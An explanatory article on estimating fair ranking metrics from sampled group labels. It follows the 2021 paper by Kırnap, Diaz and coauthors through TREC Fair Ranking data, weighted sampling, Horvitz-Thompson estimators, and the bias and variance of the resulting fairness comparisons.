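# Estimating fair ranking metrics with incomplete judgments: the 2021 paper by Kırnap, Diaz and coauthors

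## Why fair ranking metrics lack labels: the case of TREC Fair Ranking

Fair ranking metrics compare the attention a search engine or recommender gives to different groups of people with the attention those groups should get. To compute one, an evaluator normally needs to know which group each ranked item is associated with, but most systems don't record this. In *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (Web Conference, 2021), Ömer Kırnap, Fernando Diaz, Asia Biega, Michael Ekstrand, Ben Carterette and Emine Yılmaz conclude that labels for a fraction of the items are enough if the evaluator chooses those items by planned random sampling and weights each label to correct for how likely its item was to be chosen.

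A ranking is an ordering of items, such as papers for a search query or applicants for a university place. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search, grade rankings with relevance judgments, which record whether an item answers a given query. These grades measure how well a ranking serves the searcher, but not how it affects the provider, the person or organisation behind an item, such as a book's author or a shop on a marketplace. Biega, Diaz and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track*, point out that providers who cannot reach an audience may move to another platform or leave their industry, and that a music service on which indigenous musicians are hard to find may worsen an existing inequity.

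Group fairness concerns how different groups of providers fare, with groups defined by a trait such as sex, ethnicity or country. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives an example with eight university applicants, four of them women. The four highest-ranked applicants get an interview. Ranking by school grades and test scores puts one woman in the top four. Swapping the applicants in fourth and fifth place makes it two, which matches women's share of the pool. A group's target is the share of places, or of attention, that it should have under the chosen idea of fairness, and in this example the target is women's share of the pool. Without a record of each applicant's sex, nobody could tell that the first list fell short of it.

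Counting a group's members in the top four gives first and fourth place equal weight. But people read results from the top and many stop early, so an item's chance of being noticed falls with each step down the list. Exposure is the attention an item or group can expect, given the ranks it holds. A group may hold half the places in a list but get only a small part of the exposure if its members are at the bottom.

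A fair ranking evaluation can lack some relevance judgments, some group labels, or both. A relevance judgment applies to one query and one item, so each new query needs new judgments, but an assessor can usually make them by reading the item. A group label records which group an item's provider belongs to. It can be reused across queries, but assessors often can't infer it from the item, and asking the provider may be unlawful or unwelcome. In *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2026) cite legal and ethical constraints as well as lack of data, and call human annotation too costly for most settings. The "incomplete judgments" in the 2021 paper's title are group labels. In their experiments, Kırnap and colleagues assume that all relevance judgments are available and leave only the group labels incomplete.

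### Academic search, 2019 and 2020

Three of the paper's six authors, Biega, Diaz and Ekstrand, had met the problem of missing labels while helping to run the Fair Ranking track at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, which sets shared tasks for research teams. Organisers publish data and queries, teams submit the rankings their systems produce, known as runs, and the organisers score them. All three helped run the first two of the track's four editions, which were held from 2019 to 2022, and Ekstrand also helped run the last two.

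The 2019 edition used academic papers and queries from the search engine Semantic Scholar, and the providers were the papers' authors. Its metric assumes a reader who starts at the top of the ranking. After a relevant paper, the reader is satisfied and stops with probability 0.7. A reader who is not satisfied goes on to the next paper with probability 0.5. First place has an exposure of 1. Second place has 0.5 if the paper above it is irrelevant and 0.15 if it is relevant, and third place below two relevant papers has about 0.02. The organisers credited each paper's exposure to its authors and added it up over sequences of 25,000 queries, many of them repeats, so a system could make up for a group's lost exposure in one ranking by giving it more in another.

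They then compared two shares for each group *g*. E(g) is the group's share of all exposure. R(g) is its share of all relevance, which depends on the papers in the pool and not on their order. Unfairness is the distance between the two sets of shares:

Δ = √ Σ (E(g) − R(g))², summed over the groups

A group whose authors wrote 60% of the relevant material should get 60% of the exposure. If there are two groups and this one gets 80%, Δ is about 0.28; a perfectly proportional system scores 0. Because E and R are both shares of a total, an author with no group label distorts the figures for every group, including groups whose own labels are complete. Because exposure drops so steeply with rank, a missing label in first place can cause a much larger error than one in fifth.

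Biega and colleagues ruled out grouping authors by gender because existing data did not contain it and publishing new gender annotations raised ethical and privacy problems. They also considered university prestige but found no classification that covered universities outside the United States. Instead, NIST assessors used the affiliations printed on the papers to record the country where each author worked, and the organisers sorted the countries into more and less developed economies by the International Monetary Fund's levels. The organisers also split authors into four bands by h-index, a measure of how often others cite a researcher's papers. The order of the submitted systems changed with the grouping, so labels for one trait could not replace labels for another.

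Assessors annotated 2,866 of the 5,620 documents, and 2,823, about half the total, ended up with country data. Some of the rest had more than 25 authors, and the organisers had excluded these on purpose. A software bug also excluded a number of papers with medium-sized author lists. Others had no accessible PDF, or too little information in the text to identify their authors' countries. None of these reasons removed papers at random. Among the papers with country data, 308, or about 11%, came entirely from developing economies. If none of the unlabelled papers did, the figure for the whole pool would be about 5%, and if all of them did, it would be about 55%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true figure can't be determined from the counts alone. The organisers wrote that they did not know how strongly missingness was correlated with protected characteristics, or how it affected the systems'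 scores.

The organisers also acknowledged that the benchmark had to be a reranking task because the metric needed a group label for every author and a relevance judgment for every document. Teams reordered small sets of papers that Semantic Scholar had already shown in its top six positions, rather than searching the whole collection. If the engine tended to give those positions to papers from dominant groups, reordering could not bring back the relevant papers it had placed lower down. The organisers feared, too, that reordering a handful of documents might be a trivial fairness problem.

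Relevance judgments were complete in 2019 only because the organisers derived them from clicks, counting a paper as relevant to a query if at least one searcher had clicked on it. They conceded that searchers may click on famous names, which is the bias the track was meant to counteract. Complete relevance judgments are therefore not necessarily reliable, and the 2021 paper's assumption that they are complete does not solve this problem.

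The organisers changed the metric to expected exposure for 2020, as Biega, Diaz and colleagues (2021) describe in *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track*. Any single list has to place one of two equally relevant papers above the other, so systems now returned 100 rankings for the same query, and the metric measured each group's exposure over all of them. The target was the exposure the group would get from an ideal system that always ranks relevant papers above irrelevant ones and otherwise orders papers at random. The score for a query is again the square root of a sum of squares, this time of the differences between actual and target exposure, and the organisers averaged it over queries.

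The new metric treats equally relevant papers more sensibly, but it needs just as many labels because it still sums exposure over all the authors in a group. NIST assessors continued to record authors' countries and began recording the type of institution. Alongside the reranking task, the track added a retrieval task in which systems selected 100 papers from the whole collection. It received 5 of the 28 runs. The number of evaluation queries fell from 635 to 200, and the organisers again attributed the size of the set to the work of annotating every author. Coverage did not improve, however. The overview describes all the candidates for the reranking test as annotated, but its table lists only 2,114 of 4,693 documents as annotated and 2,008 (43%) as having country data. Perhaps the assessors received every candidate but could label fewer than half. The cut-off for long author lists had also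 dropped from 25 names to 10.

### Wikipedia, 2021 and 2022

The track then moved from academic search to Wikipedia. Its imagined users were members of WikiProjects, groups of volunteer editors who look after the articles on one topic and want a list of articles to work on. Because a Wikipedia article has many writers, the group labels now described the article's subject rather than its provider. They recorded the continents the article concerned and, in a biography, the person's gender. The organisers took these labels from Wikidata, the structured database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, so nobody had to annotate them by hand.

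In Task 1 each system returned a single ranking of 1,000 articles per query. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track*, scored its fairness by attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF):

AWRF(L) = 1 − JS(e, t)

Here *e* is the list of exposure shares that ranking *L* gives to the groups. The article at rank *i* has a weight of 1 / log₂ max(*i*, 2), which is 1 for the first two places, 0.63 for the third and 0.5 for the fourth. A group's share is the sum of its articles' weights divided by the total for all groups. The target *t* is the average of the groups' shares among the relevant articles and their shares of the world's population (for gender, near-equal shares of men and women). The organisers chose this average as a compromise, because matching Wikipedia as it stands would reward systems for repeating its known biases, while strictly equal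 shares would ignore real differences in what is relevant to a topic.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of shares differ. It is the average of KL(e, m) and KL(t, m), where *m* is the midpoint of *e* and *t*, and KL(p, q) = Σ p log₂(p/q). It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no overlap, so an AWRF of 1 means the ranking matches the target exactly. The 2021 runs scored between 0.62 and 0.83. The organisers multiplied AWRF by a standard measure of relevance to get the final score, so that a system had to do well on both.

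The labels available from Wikidata were also incomplete. Nearly all biographies (99.98%) had a gender on Wikidata, but only 73% of the people there had an entry for country of citizenship, and Ekstrand and colleagues could not easily tell whether the gaps were random or more common for some regions. They treated "unknown" as its own group for both location and gender. This combines articles that have no label to record, such as a gender for a species of grass, with articles whose label is missing, such as one on a politician whose citizenship nobody has entered. *TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), the instructions for the following year's teams, describes an unknown gender as "missing data or not a biography".

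The treatment of unlabelled articles depended on the task. In Task 2, systems returned 100 rankings per query and the organisers measured expected exposure. They kept the unknown group in the calculation and based its target exposure on the number of relevant articles without a label, so a system did well if it gave the group about that much exposure. This is reasonable for the grass but harder to defend for the politician, because the exposure that article receives is not counted towards the politician's continent.

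In Task 1 the organisers ignored articles whose location and gender were both unknown, so these added no exposure to any group and did not count towards the target. They made up about 2.07 million of the collection's 6.02 million articles, roughly a third. For the training query on agriculture, this excluded 3,767 of 6,964 relevant articles.

Dropping articles with missing labels can make a ranking that favours one group appear to favour the other. Suppose a ranking has four articles, the first two about group A and the last two about group B, and the target is equal exposure for the two groups. Group A gets 64% of the exposure, and AWRF is 0.986. If the second article's label is missing and the article is dropped, group A's share falls to 47%, AWRF rises to 0.999, and the same ranking appears to lean slightly towards B. Dropping articles does no such harm when a missing label means that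 the trait does not apply, but an evaluator who sees only "unknown" cannot tell whether that is true.

The 2021 relevance judgments were also incomplete. NIST assessors made them for the evaluation queries by tiered pooling, judging only the top results of the submitted runs, in order of priority. They covered the first 20 places of every Task 1 ranking and, for about three quarters of the queries, the first 5 places of the first 25 rankings in each Task 2 submission. The organisers counted unjudged articles as irrelevant and cut the runs back to roughly the part that the assessors had covered. Treating unjudged articles as irrelevant is crude, but articles without a group label have no comparable default, because there is no natural group to assign them to.

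In 2022 the organisers used the WikiProjects' existing lists of articles instead of collecting new relevance judgments. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*, warn that almost all such lists are incomplete, so an article's absence does not prove it irrelevant. The track kept AWRF and its handling of unknowns but increased the number of traits from two to nine, including the subject's occupation and the location of an article's sources. Citizenship coverage was 74%. Because the data on sources had many gaps, assessors labelled 15,000 more items by hand, and they found it hard to work out which country a website or publisher belonged to. Assessors who labelled the same publisher agreed 84% of the time. Human labelling therefore fills gaps but introduces some errors, which carry over to any method that relies on it, whether people label a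 sample or every item.

Both Wikipedia overviews appeared after the 2021 paper, but neither cites it or describes an estimate that weights labels by their chance of selection. Across the four editions, the organisers used the labels they could get and adapted the evaluation by shrinking the task to small pools of papers, leaving articles out of the sums, or adding an extra category for them. Kırnap and colleagues instead sample the labels and keep the ranking and the metric as they are. In 2019, a paper might lack a label because its PDF was unavailable, and nobody could say how likely that was for one group compared with another. When the evaluator draws the sample, each item's chance of selection is known in advance, so the estimate can correct for it.

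## Choosing which items to label and estimating the metrics

Kırnap and colleagues measure each group's exposure and its share of the top places in a ranking. Both are sums over the ranked items, so an evaluator can estimate them from labels for a random sample of those items.

### The metrics

A group's share is the fraction of the first *k* places that its items hold:

p(g) = (number of items from group *g* in the top *k*) / *k*

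The paper uses *k* = 30. If women wrote 12 of the first 30 books in a list, their share is 40%. The paper compares this share with one of three targets. The parity target is the same for every group, so it is 50% when there are two groups. The corpus target is the group's share of the whole collection, and the relevance target is its share of the items relevant to the query. Suppose women wrote 30% of the books in the collection and 45% of the relevant ones. Their 40% share of the list is then below the parity target, above the corpus target and slightly below the relevance target.

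Parity requires no labels beyond those for the ranking itself. The corpus and relevance targets depend on items that may lie far outside the top 30, so an evaluator has to take these targets from another source or estimate them too. Only the relevance target uses relevance judgments, so it is the only one affected by the paper's assumption that those judgments are complete.

The paper has four ways to compare a share p(g) with its target t(g), each of them a sum over the groups:

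- difference: Σ (p(g) − t(g))
- absolute difference: Σ |p(g) − t(g)|
- squared difference: Σ (p(g) − t(g))²
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ t(g) log(t(g) / p(g))

Under parity, the list of books scores 0, 0.2, 0.02 and (with base-2 logarithms) about 0.029. The zero results from a fault in the formula. Women are 0.1 below their target and men are 0.1 above theirs, so the differences cancel out. This happens for every ranking because the groups' shares add up to one and so do their targets.

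The difference is informative when taken for a single group. For women it is −0.1, which gives both the size and the direction of the gap. The other comparisons lose the direction. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) criticizes measures based on absolute differences and KL divergence because they don't show whether a ranking gives the disadvantaged group too much or too little. Squaring the difference also removes its sign.

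Measures of this kind go back to *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (Yang and Stoyanovich, 2016), which compared groups' shares of the top 10, top 20 and so on with their shares of the population, and gave the later cut-offs less weight. Researchers still use its KL measure, for example in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026). Yang and Stoyanovich put the ranking's shares first in the divergence, whereas Kırnap and colleagues put the target first. Both versions give about 0.029 for the list of books, but if a group has no items in the top *k*, the 2016 version stays finite while the 2021 version divides by zero and becomes infinite. With sampled labels, this can happen even to a well-represented group if the sample misses all its members.

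The exposure metric gives more credit for higher places:

e(g) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^(r − 1), summed over the ranks *r* of the group's items

The exposure formula comes from *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, by Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020). Four of its five authors also worked on the 2021 paper. The patience parameter γ is the chance that a reader who has looked at one item goes on to the next. If γ is 0.5, the first item gets an exposure of 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. The factor 1 − γ keeps total exposure from exceeding 1. Exposure here depends only on rank. In the formula that Biega and colleagues used for TREC 2020, a relevant paper also reduced the exposure of the papers below it.

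Diaz and colleagues compared each item's exposure with what it would get from an ideal system, the same kind of target that TREC 2020 used for groups. The 2021 paper sets no target for exposure. Its metric measures how much exposure a group gets, so evaluators must supply a standard to judge whether that amount is fair.

### The sampling plan

Kırnap and colleagues chose which items to label by group using a sampling plan from Aslam and Pavlu's *A Practical Sampling Strategy for Efficient Retrieval Evaluation* (2007). Aslam and Pavlu wanted to evaluate search systems with fewer relevance judgments. In one of their tests, they used about 200 judgments per query and ranked 129 systems in nearly the same order as the official TREC evaluation, which used 1,737.

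The plan starts by giving each rank a weight. As Aslam, Pavlu and Yilmaz (2005) explain in *Measure-based Metasearch*, measures of search quality already contain such weights. Precision at 10, the fraction of the first ten items that are relevant, gives each of those items a weight of 1/10 and everything below them a weight of zero. Average precision is subtler. It takes the precision at the rank of each relevant item and averages the results, so an item in first place affects the precision at every rank below it, while an item in last place affects only its own. In *A Sampling Technique for Efficiently Estimating Measures of Query Retrieval Performance* (Aslam, Pavlu and Yilmaz, 2005), the same three researchers write average precision as a sum over pairs of ranks. Adding up the weights of all the pairs that involve rank *r*, and scaling them so that the total over all ranks is one, gives:

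W(r) = (1 / 2Z) × (1 + 1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/Z)

*Z* is the length of the list. In a list of 100 items, W(r) is 0.031 for first place, 0.011 for thirtieth and 0.005 for last. The weight declines gradually, and the last item still has about a sixth of the first item's weight.

An evaluator usually wants to compare several systems that rank the same items differently. The plan averages each item's weight over all the systems' lists, so that one sample serves every system. For example, an item that one system ranks first and another ranks hundredth gets a weight of 0.018. Aslam and Pavlu found their estimates almost as accurate for systems that had not contributed to the weights as for those that had. However, an item that only a new system retrieves has no chance of selection. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) shows that weighted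 estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average over all possible samples, provided every item that counts towards the metric has some chance of selection.

Let *m* be the number of items the evaluator will label. The evaluator sorts the items by average weight and cuts the sorted list into buckets of *m* items each. A bucket's probability, *b*, is the sum of its items' weights. The evaluator then draws *m* times from the buckets, with replacement. If a bucket comes up three times, the evaluator picks three different items from it uniformly at random and labels them. In Aslam and Pavlu's illustration, *m* is 14 and six buckets come up 7, 4, 2, 0, 1 and 0 times.

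Picking the 14 items this way lets the evaluator calculate each item's inclusion probability, the chance that it ends up in the sample. This is notoriously difficult for most plans that draw without replacement and with unequal chances. A bucket with probability *b* comes up *mb* times on average in *m* draws. Each time, one of its *m* items enters the sample, and all of them have the same chance. So an average of *mb* items enter the sample from the bucket, and each item's inclusion probability is *mb*/*m* = *b*.

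The result is exact only for full buckets. If the number of items is not a multiple of *m*, the last bucket is smaller, so fewer items compete for its draws and each has a higher chance than *b*. Aslam and Pavlu call this negligible, which is reasonable when the sample is a small part of the pool but less so at high sampling rates. With ten items and six labels, W(r) gives the last four items a bucket probability of 0.26, but each has a true inclusion probability of about 0.38. Dividing by 0.26 would give them about one and a half times their proper weight. The inclusion probabilities in any plan with a fixed sample size must add up to that size, as the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* shows, but the probabilities from W(r) add up to about 5.5 instead of 6.

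### The estimators

A sample drawn by this plan contains too many items from the top of the rankings, and simply counting the group's members in it would give a distorted share. The remedy is to divide each sampled value by its item's inclusion probability, a method named after Horvitz and Thompson (1952), who described it in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. Writing π for the inclusion probability, the estimates are:

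estimated p(g) = (1/*k*) Σ 1/π, summed over the labelled items of group *g* in the top *k*

estimated e(g) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^(r − 1) / π, summed over all the labelled items of group *g*

An item with an inclusion probability of 0.1 appears in one sample in ten and counts as ten items when it does, so over many samples it counts as one item on average. An item with a probability of 0.5 appears five times as often but counts as only two items, so its average is also one. Because this holds for every item, both estimates are unbiased wherever the group's members are in the ranking. Uniform sampling is the special case in which every inclusion probability equals the sampling rate, the fraction of all group labels that the evaluator collects.

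Unequal chances thus leave the estimate correct on average, and they are used to reduce its variance, the average squared distance of an estimate from its mean. Aslam and Pavlu give an example in which an evaluator uses random draws to estimate the fraction of relevant documents in a set of 1,000, of which 250 are relevant. If every document has the same chance of being drawn, the variance of a single draw is 0.1875. If all the relevant documents are in the top half, and the evaluator draws from that half three times as often as from the bottom half and corrects for the unequal chances, the variance drops to 0.1042. For a sample of 500, this shrinks the 95% margin of error from 0.038 to 0.028. Uniform sampling would need about 900 draws to reach the same margin.

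The gain depends on guessing well where the relevant documents are. If all 250 were in the bottom half, the same calculation gives a variance of 0.4375, more than double that of uniform sampling. For relevance the guess is safe, because search engines try to put relevant documents first. But a ranking that treats a group badly puts its members near the bottom, where documents are least likely to be sampled under W(r), so the estimate of the group's share may be least precise in the cases that most concern an auditor.

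Exposure is less vulnerable to not knowing where the group's members are. Schnabel and colleagues show that the best plan samples each item in proportion to its contribution to the metric. A group member in thirtieth place adds as much to the group's share of the top 30 as one in first place, but adds almost nothing to the group's exposure. Sampling the top more heavily therefore suits exposure even without that information.

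### A worked example

Take a single ranking of six items in which the group's members hold ranks 1, 3 and 4. With *k* = 6, the group's true share is 0.5. The evaluator can afford two labels, so the buckets are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Let their probabilities be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which are rounder and steeper than the 0.49, 0.30 and 0.21 that W(r) would give. If the sample consists of items 1 and 3, both are members, and the estimated share is (1/0.6 + 1/0.3) / 6 = 0.833. The possible samples are:

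| Items labelled | Probability | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.278 |
| 1, with 3 or 4 | 0.18 | 0.833 |
| 2, with 3 or 4 | 0.18 | 0.556 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.09 | 1.111 |
| 1, with 5 or 6 | 0.06 | 0.278 |
| 2, with 5 or 6 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 3 or 4, with 5 or 6 | 0.06 | 0.556 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.01 | 0 |

The estimates, weighted by their probabilities, add up to exactly 0.5. No single sample gives that figure, and the sample of items 3 and 4 gives 1.11, which is impossible for a share. An evaluator sees only one row of the table, so the estimate can be far from 0.5 even though the estimator is unbiased over all the rows.

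The estimated shares of the two groups also need not add up to one. When the sample is items 1 and 3, the group's estimated share is 0.833 and the other group's is 0. The summed difference is zero for any real ranking, so the formula as printed measures only sampling error when applied to estimates. The sum is −0.167 under every target for this sample, and 0.111 when the sample is items 3 and 4.

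Aslam and Pavlu describe a variant that rules out impossible shares. It divides the weighted count of the group's members by the weighted count of all items in the sample, instead of by a known total such as *k*. Items 3 and 4 then give a share of 1. But Aslam and Pavlu acknowledge that this ratio may be biased, and in the six-item example it averages 0.594. They found the bias negligible in their tests, which used far larger samples.

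In the example, the bucket plan improves the estimate of exposure much more than the estimate of the group's share. For the group's share, the root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical size of the gap between estimated and actual values, is 0.32 if the evaluator picks two of the six items uniformly at random and 0.30 with the bucket plan. For exposure with γ = 0.5, where the true value is 0.69, the bucket plan cuts the RMSE from 0.68 to 0.34. Most of the group's exposure comes from the item in first place, which the evaluator picks a third of the time with uniform sampling and 60% of the time with the bucket plan.

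### Using a label more than once

An item's group label is the same for every query, so it can be reused for every query and system whose results include the item. The estimates for different systems use the same labels and inclusion probabilities and differ only in the ranks the systems give the items.

Reusing labels across queries takes some care, because an item that appears in the results of several queries may have had several chances to be selected. Suppose an evaluator draws an independent sample for each of two queries, and a book's inclusion probability is 0.3 in one and 0.2 in the other. If the evaluator pools the labels, the probability that the book has a label is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, so dividing by 0.3 would give the book too much weight.

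The estimate can also include labels the evaluator already has. Aslam and Pavlu give such items an inclusion probability of 1, even if the random draw also picks them. An author who has stated their gender in a public profile then counts once, and the sampled items represent only the authors whose gender is not on record.

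## How accurate the estimates are

Kırnap and colleagues describe their estimator as unbiased. This is true for a group's share of the top places and for its exposure, because both are sums over items, and for the signed difference between one group's share and a known target. But estimates of the absolute difference, the squared difference and the KL divergence are biased, even when they are calculated from an unbiased estimate of the share.

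### Bias in the comparisons with a target

Suppose a group is exactly on target, and one sample puts its share 0.1 too high while another puts it 0.1 too low. The two errors cancel if the evaluator averages the shares. If the evaluator squares the differences first, both come to 0.01 when the true value is 0. In general, if p̂ is an unbiased estimate of the share *p*, and *t* is a known target:

average of (p̂ − t)² = (p − t)² + variance of p̂

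This follows from writing p̂ − t as (p̂ − p) + (p − t) and squaring it. The product of the two parts averages zero because p̂ equals p on average, and the average of (p̂ − p)² is the variance by definition.

In the six-item example, the group holds three of the six places, so its true squared difference from a parity target of 0.5 is 0, but its estimate averages 0.093 over the possible samples of two labels. The other group has two of its three members in the last two places, where labels are rarest, and its estimate averages 0.463. The two averages add up to 0.556. Under parity, the true score of a ranking with two groups can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only if one group is left out entirely. The average estimate for a perfectly balanced ranking is therefore worse than the true score of the worst possible ranking. Two labels are far too few for real use, but the formula applies to samples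 of any size.

Estimates of the absolute difference are also too high on average (0.257 for the first group in the example, where the true value is again 0). They exaggerate unfairness most for the fairest rankings, because errors in the two directions cancel only when a group is far enough from its target that nearly every sample puts it on the correct side.

The estimated KL divergence is infinite when the sample misses one of the groups, which happens in 34% of samples in the six-item example. In another 12%, the two estimated shares add up to more than one and the estimate is negative, which a true KL divergence can never be. Samples from longer lists can also miss a group when the sampling rate is low. For example, if women wrote 7 of the top 30 books in a list of 100, ten labels drawn uniformly from the whole list miss all seven 47% of the time. Adding a small constant to every share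 keeps the result finite, but the result then depends on the constant.

Averaging over queries does not remove these biases. Chance errors shrink as queries accumulate, but each query's squared difference includes the variance of that query's estimate, so the average converges to the wrong value. Averaging the shares before squaring would reduce the bias from 0.093 to about 0.002 with 50 independent samples like the one in the example. However, that would be a different metric, under which a system that gives a group too many places on half the queries and too few on the other half could get a perfect score.

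The same problem occurs outside ranking. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups, most of them used in research or fairness software. In simulations, all six overestimated the variation. When the researchers divided 5,000 people evenly among more groups, from 5 up to 150, the bias grew because each group was smaller. The summed absolute difference behaves the same way, so an evaluator could find a ranking less fair by country than by sex only because there are more countries.

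Subtracting an estimate of the variance corrects the bias in the squared difference. Lum and colleagues do this for their own measure, the variance of performance across groups, and set negative results to zero. They focused on that measure because its bias has an exact formula. The absolute difference and KL divergence have no correction this simple.

### Variance and confidence intervals

The variance of a Horvitz-Thompson estimate depends on each item's inclusion probability and on the chance that two given items are both in the sample. Let *y* be what an item adds to the metric, which for the group's share is 1/*k* for each member in the top *k* and 0 for everything else. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* gives the general formula:

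variance = Σ yᵢ² (1 − πᵢ) / πᵢ + Σ yᵢyⱼ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢπⱼ)

The second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items, and πᵢⱼ is the probability that the sample contains both. Aslam and Pavlu work this out for the bucket plan in an appendix. For two items in the same bucket it is πᵢπⱼ, so the pair adds nothing to the variance. For items in different buckets it is slightly smaller, πᵢπⱼ(*m* − 1)/*m*, because a draw that goes to one bucket can't go to another. Substituting these values gives:

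variance = Σ yᵢ² (1 − πᵢ) / πᵢ − (1/*m*) Σ yᵢyⱼ, with the second sum over pairs in different buckets

In the six-item example this is 0.148 − 0.056, which is the 0.093 found above.

An evaluator with a single sample has to estimate the variance from the labelled items alone, and does so by dividing each term by the chance of observing it:

estimated variance = Σ yᵢ² (1 − πᵢ) / πᵢ² − (1/(*m* − 1)) Σ yᵢyⱼ / (πᵢπⱼ)

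The second sum again covers only pairs from different buckets. Aslam and Pavlu's printed formula for average precision also includes pairs from the same bucket, although by their own calculation these should add nothing. This is worth checking before implementing the formula.

The estimated variance is unbiased, but with few labels it can be useless. In the six-item example, it is negative (−0.062) when the sample consists of items 1 and 3. If the sample contains no members of the group, the estimated share and its estimated variance are both zero, which makes the estimate look completely certain even though the group has half the places. Aslam and Pavlu's 95% interval, two standard deviations either side of the estimate, assumes a sample large enough for the estimates to follow a bell curve.

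Suppose an evaluator labels 10 books in a longer list of 100, and women wrote 9 of the top 30, three in each block of ten. Under W(r), the books in these blocks have inclusion probabilities of 0.21, 0.15 and 0.12. The estimated share of the top 30 written by women then has a standard deviation of 0.22, so the 95% margin around the true share of 0.30 is 0.44 either way, which is too wide to be useful for one list. With independent samples for each list, the margin for the average share falls to 0.06 for 50 such lists and 0.006 for 5,000. Averaging over more lists does not correct the squared difference between the estimated share and the target. If the target is also 0.30, the true squared difference is zero, but the average estimate approaches 0.05, the value it would have if every list were 22 percentage points off target.

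Aslam and Pavlu saw the same effect of averaging in their tests on relevance. For one query, about 29 judgments gave an RMSE of roughly 0.2 for average precision. When they averaged the estimates over 50 queries, the RMSE was below 0.04.

Kırnap and colleagues report no confidence intervals, which is common in fairness research. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) observes that researchers usually report fairness metrics as single numbers, although they are noisy estimates from finite samples. It recommends confidence intervals and notes that the software package Fairlearn can produce them by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times and measuring how much the result varies. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) gives large-sample confidence intervals for the gap between two groups' error rates. Its formulas for labelled data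 use ordinary group averages, so they would need adapting to a sample that favours the top of a ranking.

Bootstrapping is risky for any comparison that is itself biased. Lum and colleagues tested 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance of performance across 100 groups. Without a correction, the intervals contained the true value in at most 15% of trials, and in none when the groups performed equally. Subtracting the sampling variance once raised coverage to between 60% and 68% when performance differed, but left it at zero when performance was equal. Resampling adds chance variation of its own, and correcting for both sources brought coverage to between 93% and 99.7%. On a census dataset, a model's true positive rate appeared to differ between racial groups and between age groups under the uncorrected intervals, but equal rates could not be ruled out under the corrected ones. An auditor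 who bootstraps a squared difference from a target could likewise find a difference that does not exist.

### Results on simulated rankings

Kırnap and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, book recommendations and runs from TREC 2019. They conclude that it is a reliable alternative to labelling every item or labelling at random. For the simulation, they used 800 systems, 50 queries and 1,000 documents, and assigned the documents to groups independently of their relevance.

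At a 10% sampling rate, weighted sampling estimated exposure with an RMSE of 0.034, compared with 0.141 for the induced method, which deletes unlabelled documents and computes the metric on the rest. Kendall's tau between the estimated and actual orderings of the systems was 0.83 for weighted sampling and 0.56 for the induced method. If there are no ties, this means that weighted sampling put about one pair of systems in twelve in the wrong order, and the induced method more than one in five.

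The induced method is inaccurate because it removes unlabelled documents and moves the remaining ones up to fill the gaps. If an evaluator labels one document in ten at random, the first labelled document is typically around tenth place, but the induced method gives it the exposure of first place. In the six-item example with γ = 0.5 and two labels drawn uniformly, the induced estimate averages 0.42, while the group's true exposure is 0.69. Using more queries would not correct this error, but weighting by inclusion probability does, because each document keeps its original rank.

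Uniform sampling is a stronger baseline because it can also give unbiased estimates of exposure. Its tau for exposure was 0.71, which means about one pair in seven was in the wrong order. Weighted sampling has a clear advantage here because of its rank weights. In a single ranking of 1,000 documents with 100 labels, W(r) gives each of the first 100 documents an inclusion probability of 0.21, compared with 0.10 under uniform sampling. This reduces the factor (1 − π)/π in the variance formula from 9 to 3.7 for the documents that receive most of the exposure.

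Results on the other metrics were mixed. For the absolute difference, uniform sampling had an RMSE of 0.025, against 0.033 for weighted sampling, though weighted sampling still ordered the systems with a tau of 0.81. Sampling first place more often than thirtieth has no benefit here, since both count equally towards a group's share. Unequal chances can even make the estimate worse. The plan averages the weights over all 800 systems, so a document that one system ranks highly and most others rank low is unlikely to be sampled, but counts for a great many documents when it is.

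The two sampling plans probably also used different estimators. The formula printed for uniform sampling divides the number of group members found by *k*, which would give about a tenth of the true share at a 10% sampling rate. An RMSE of 0.025 suggests that Kırnap and colleagues instead used an ordinary sample mean, which divides by the number of items labelled. The sample mean has an advantage over the weighted estimator because it adjusts for how many of the top 30 documents are sampled. The weighted estimator always divides by 30, so extra labels push up every group's estimated share. For a group with half the top 30 places and a 10% sampling rate, the variance for one query is about 0.10 with the sample mean and 0.15 with the fixed divisor.

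On these figures, weighted sampling would need inclusion probabilities of about 0.14 in the top 30 to match uniform sampling. W(r) gives higher probabilities than that for one ranking, but perhaps not when averaged over 800 rankings. The experiment therefore doesn't show that uniform sampling is better for estimating shares. A fairer comparison would use weighted sampling with the ratio estimator that Aslam and Pavlu describe, which divides by the weighted count of all labelled items.

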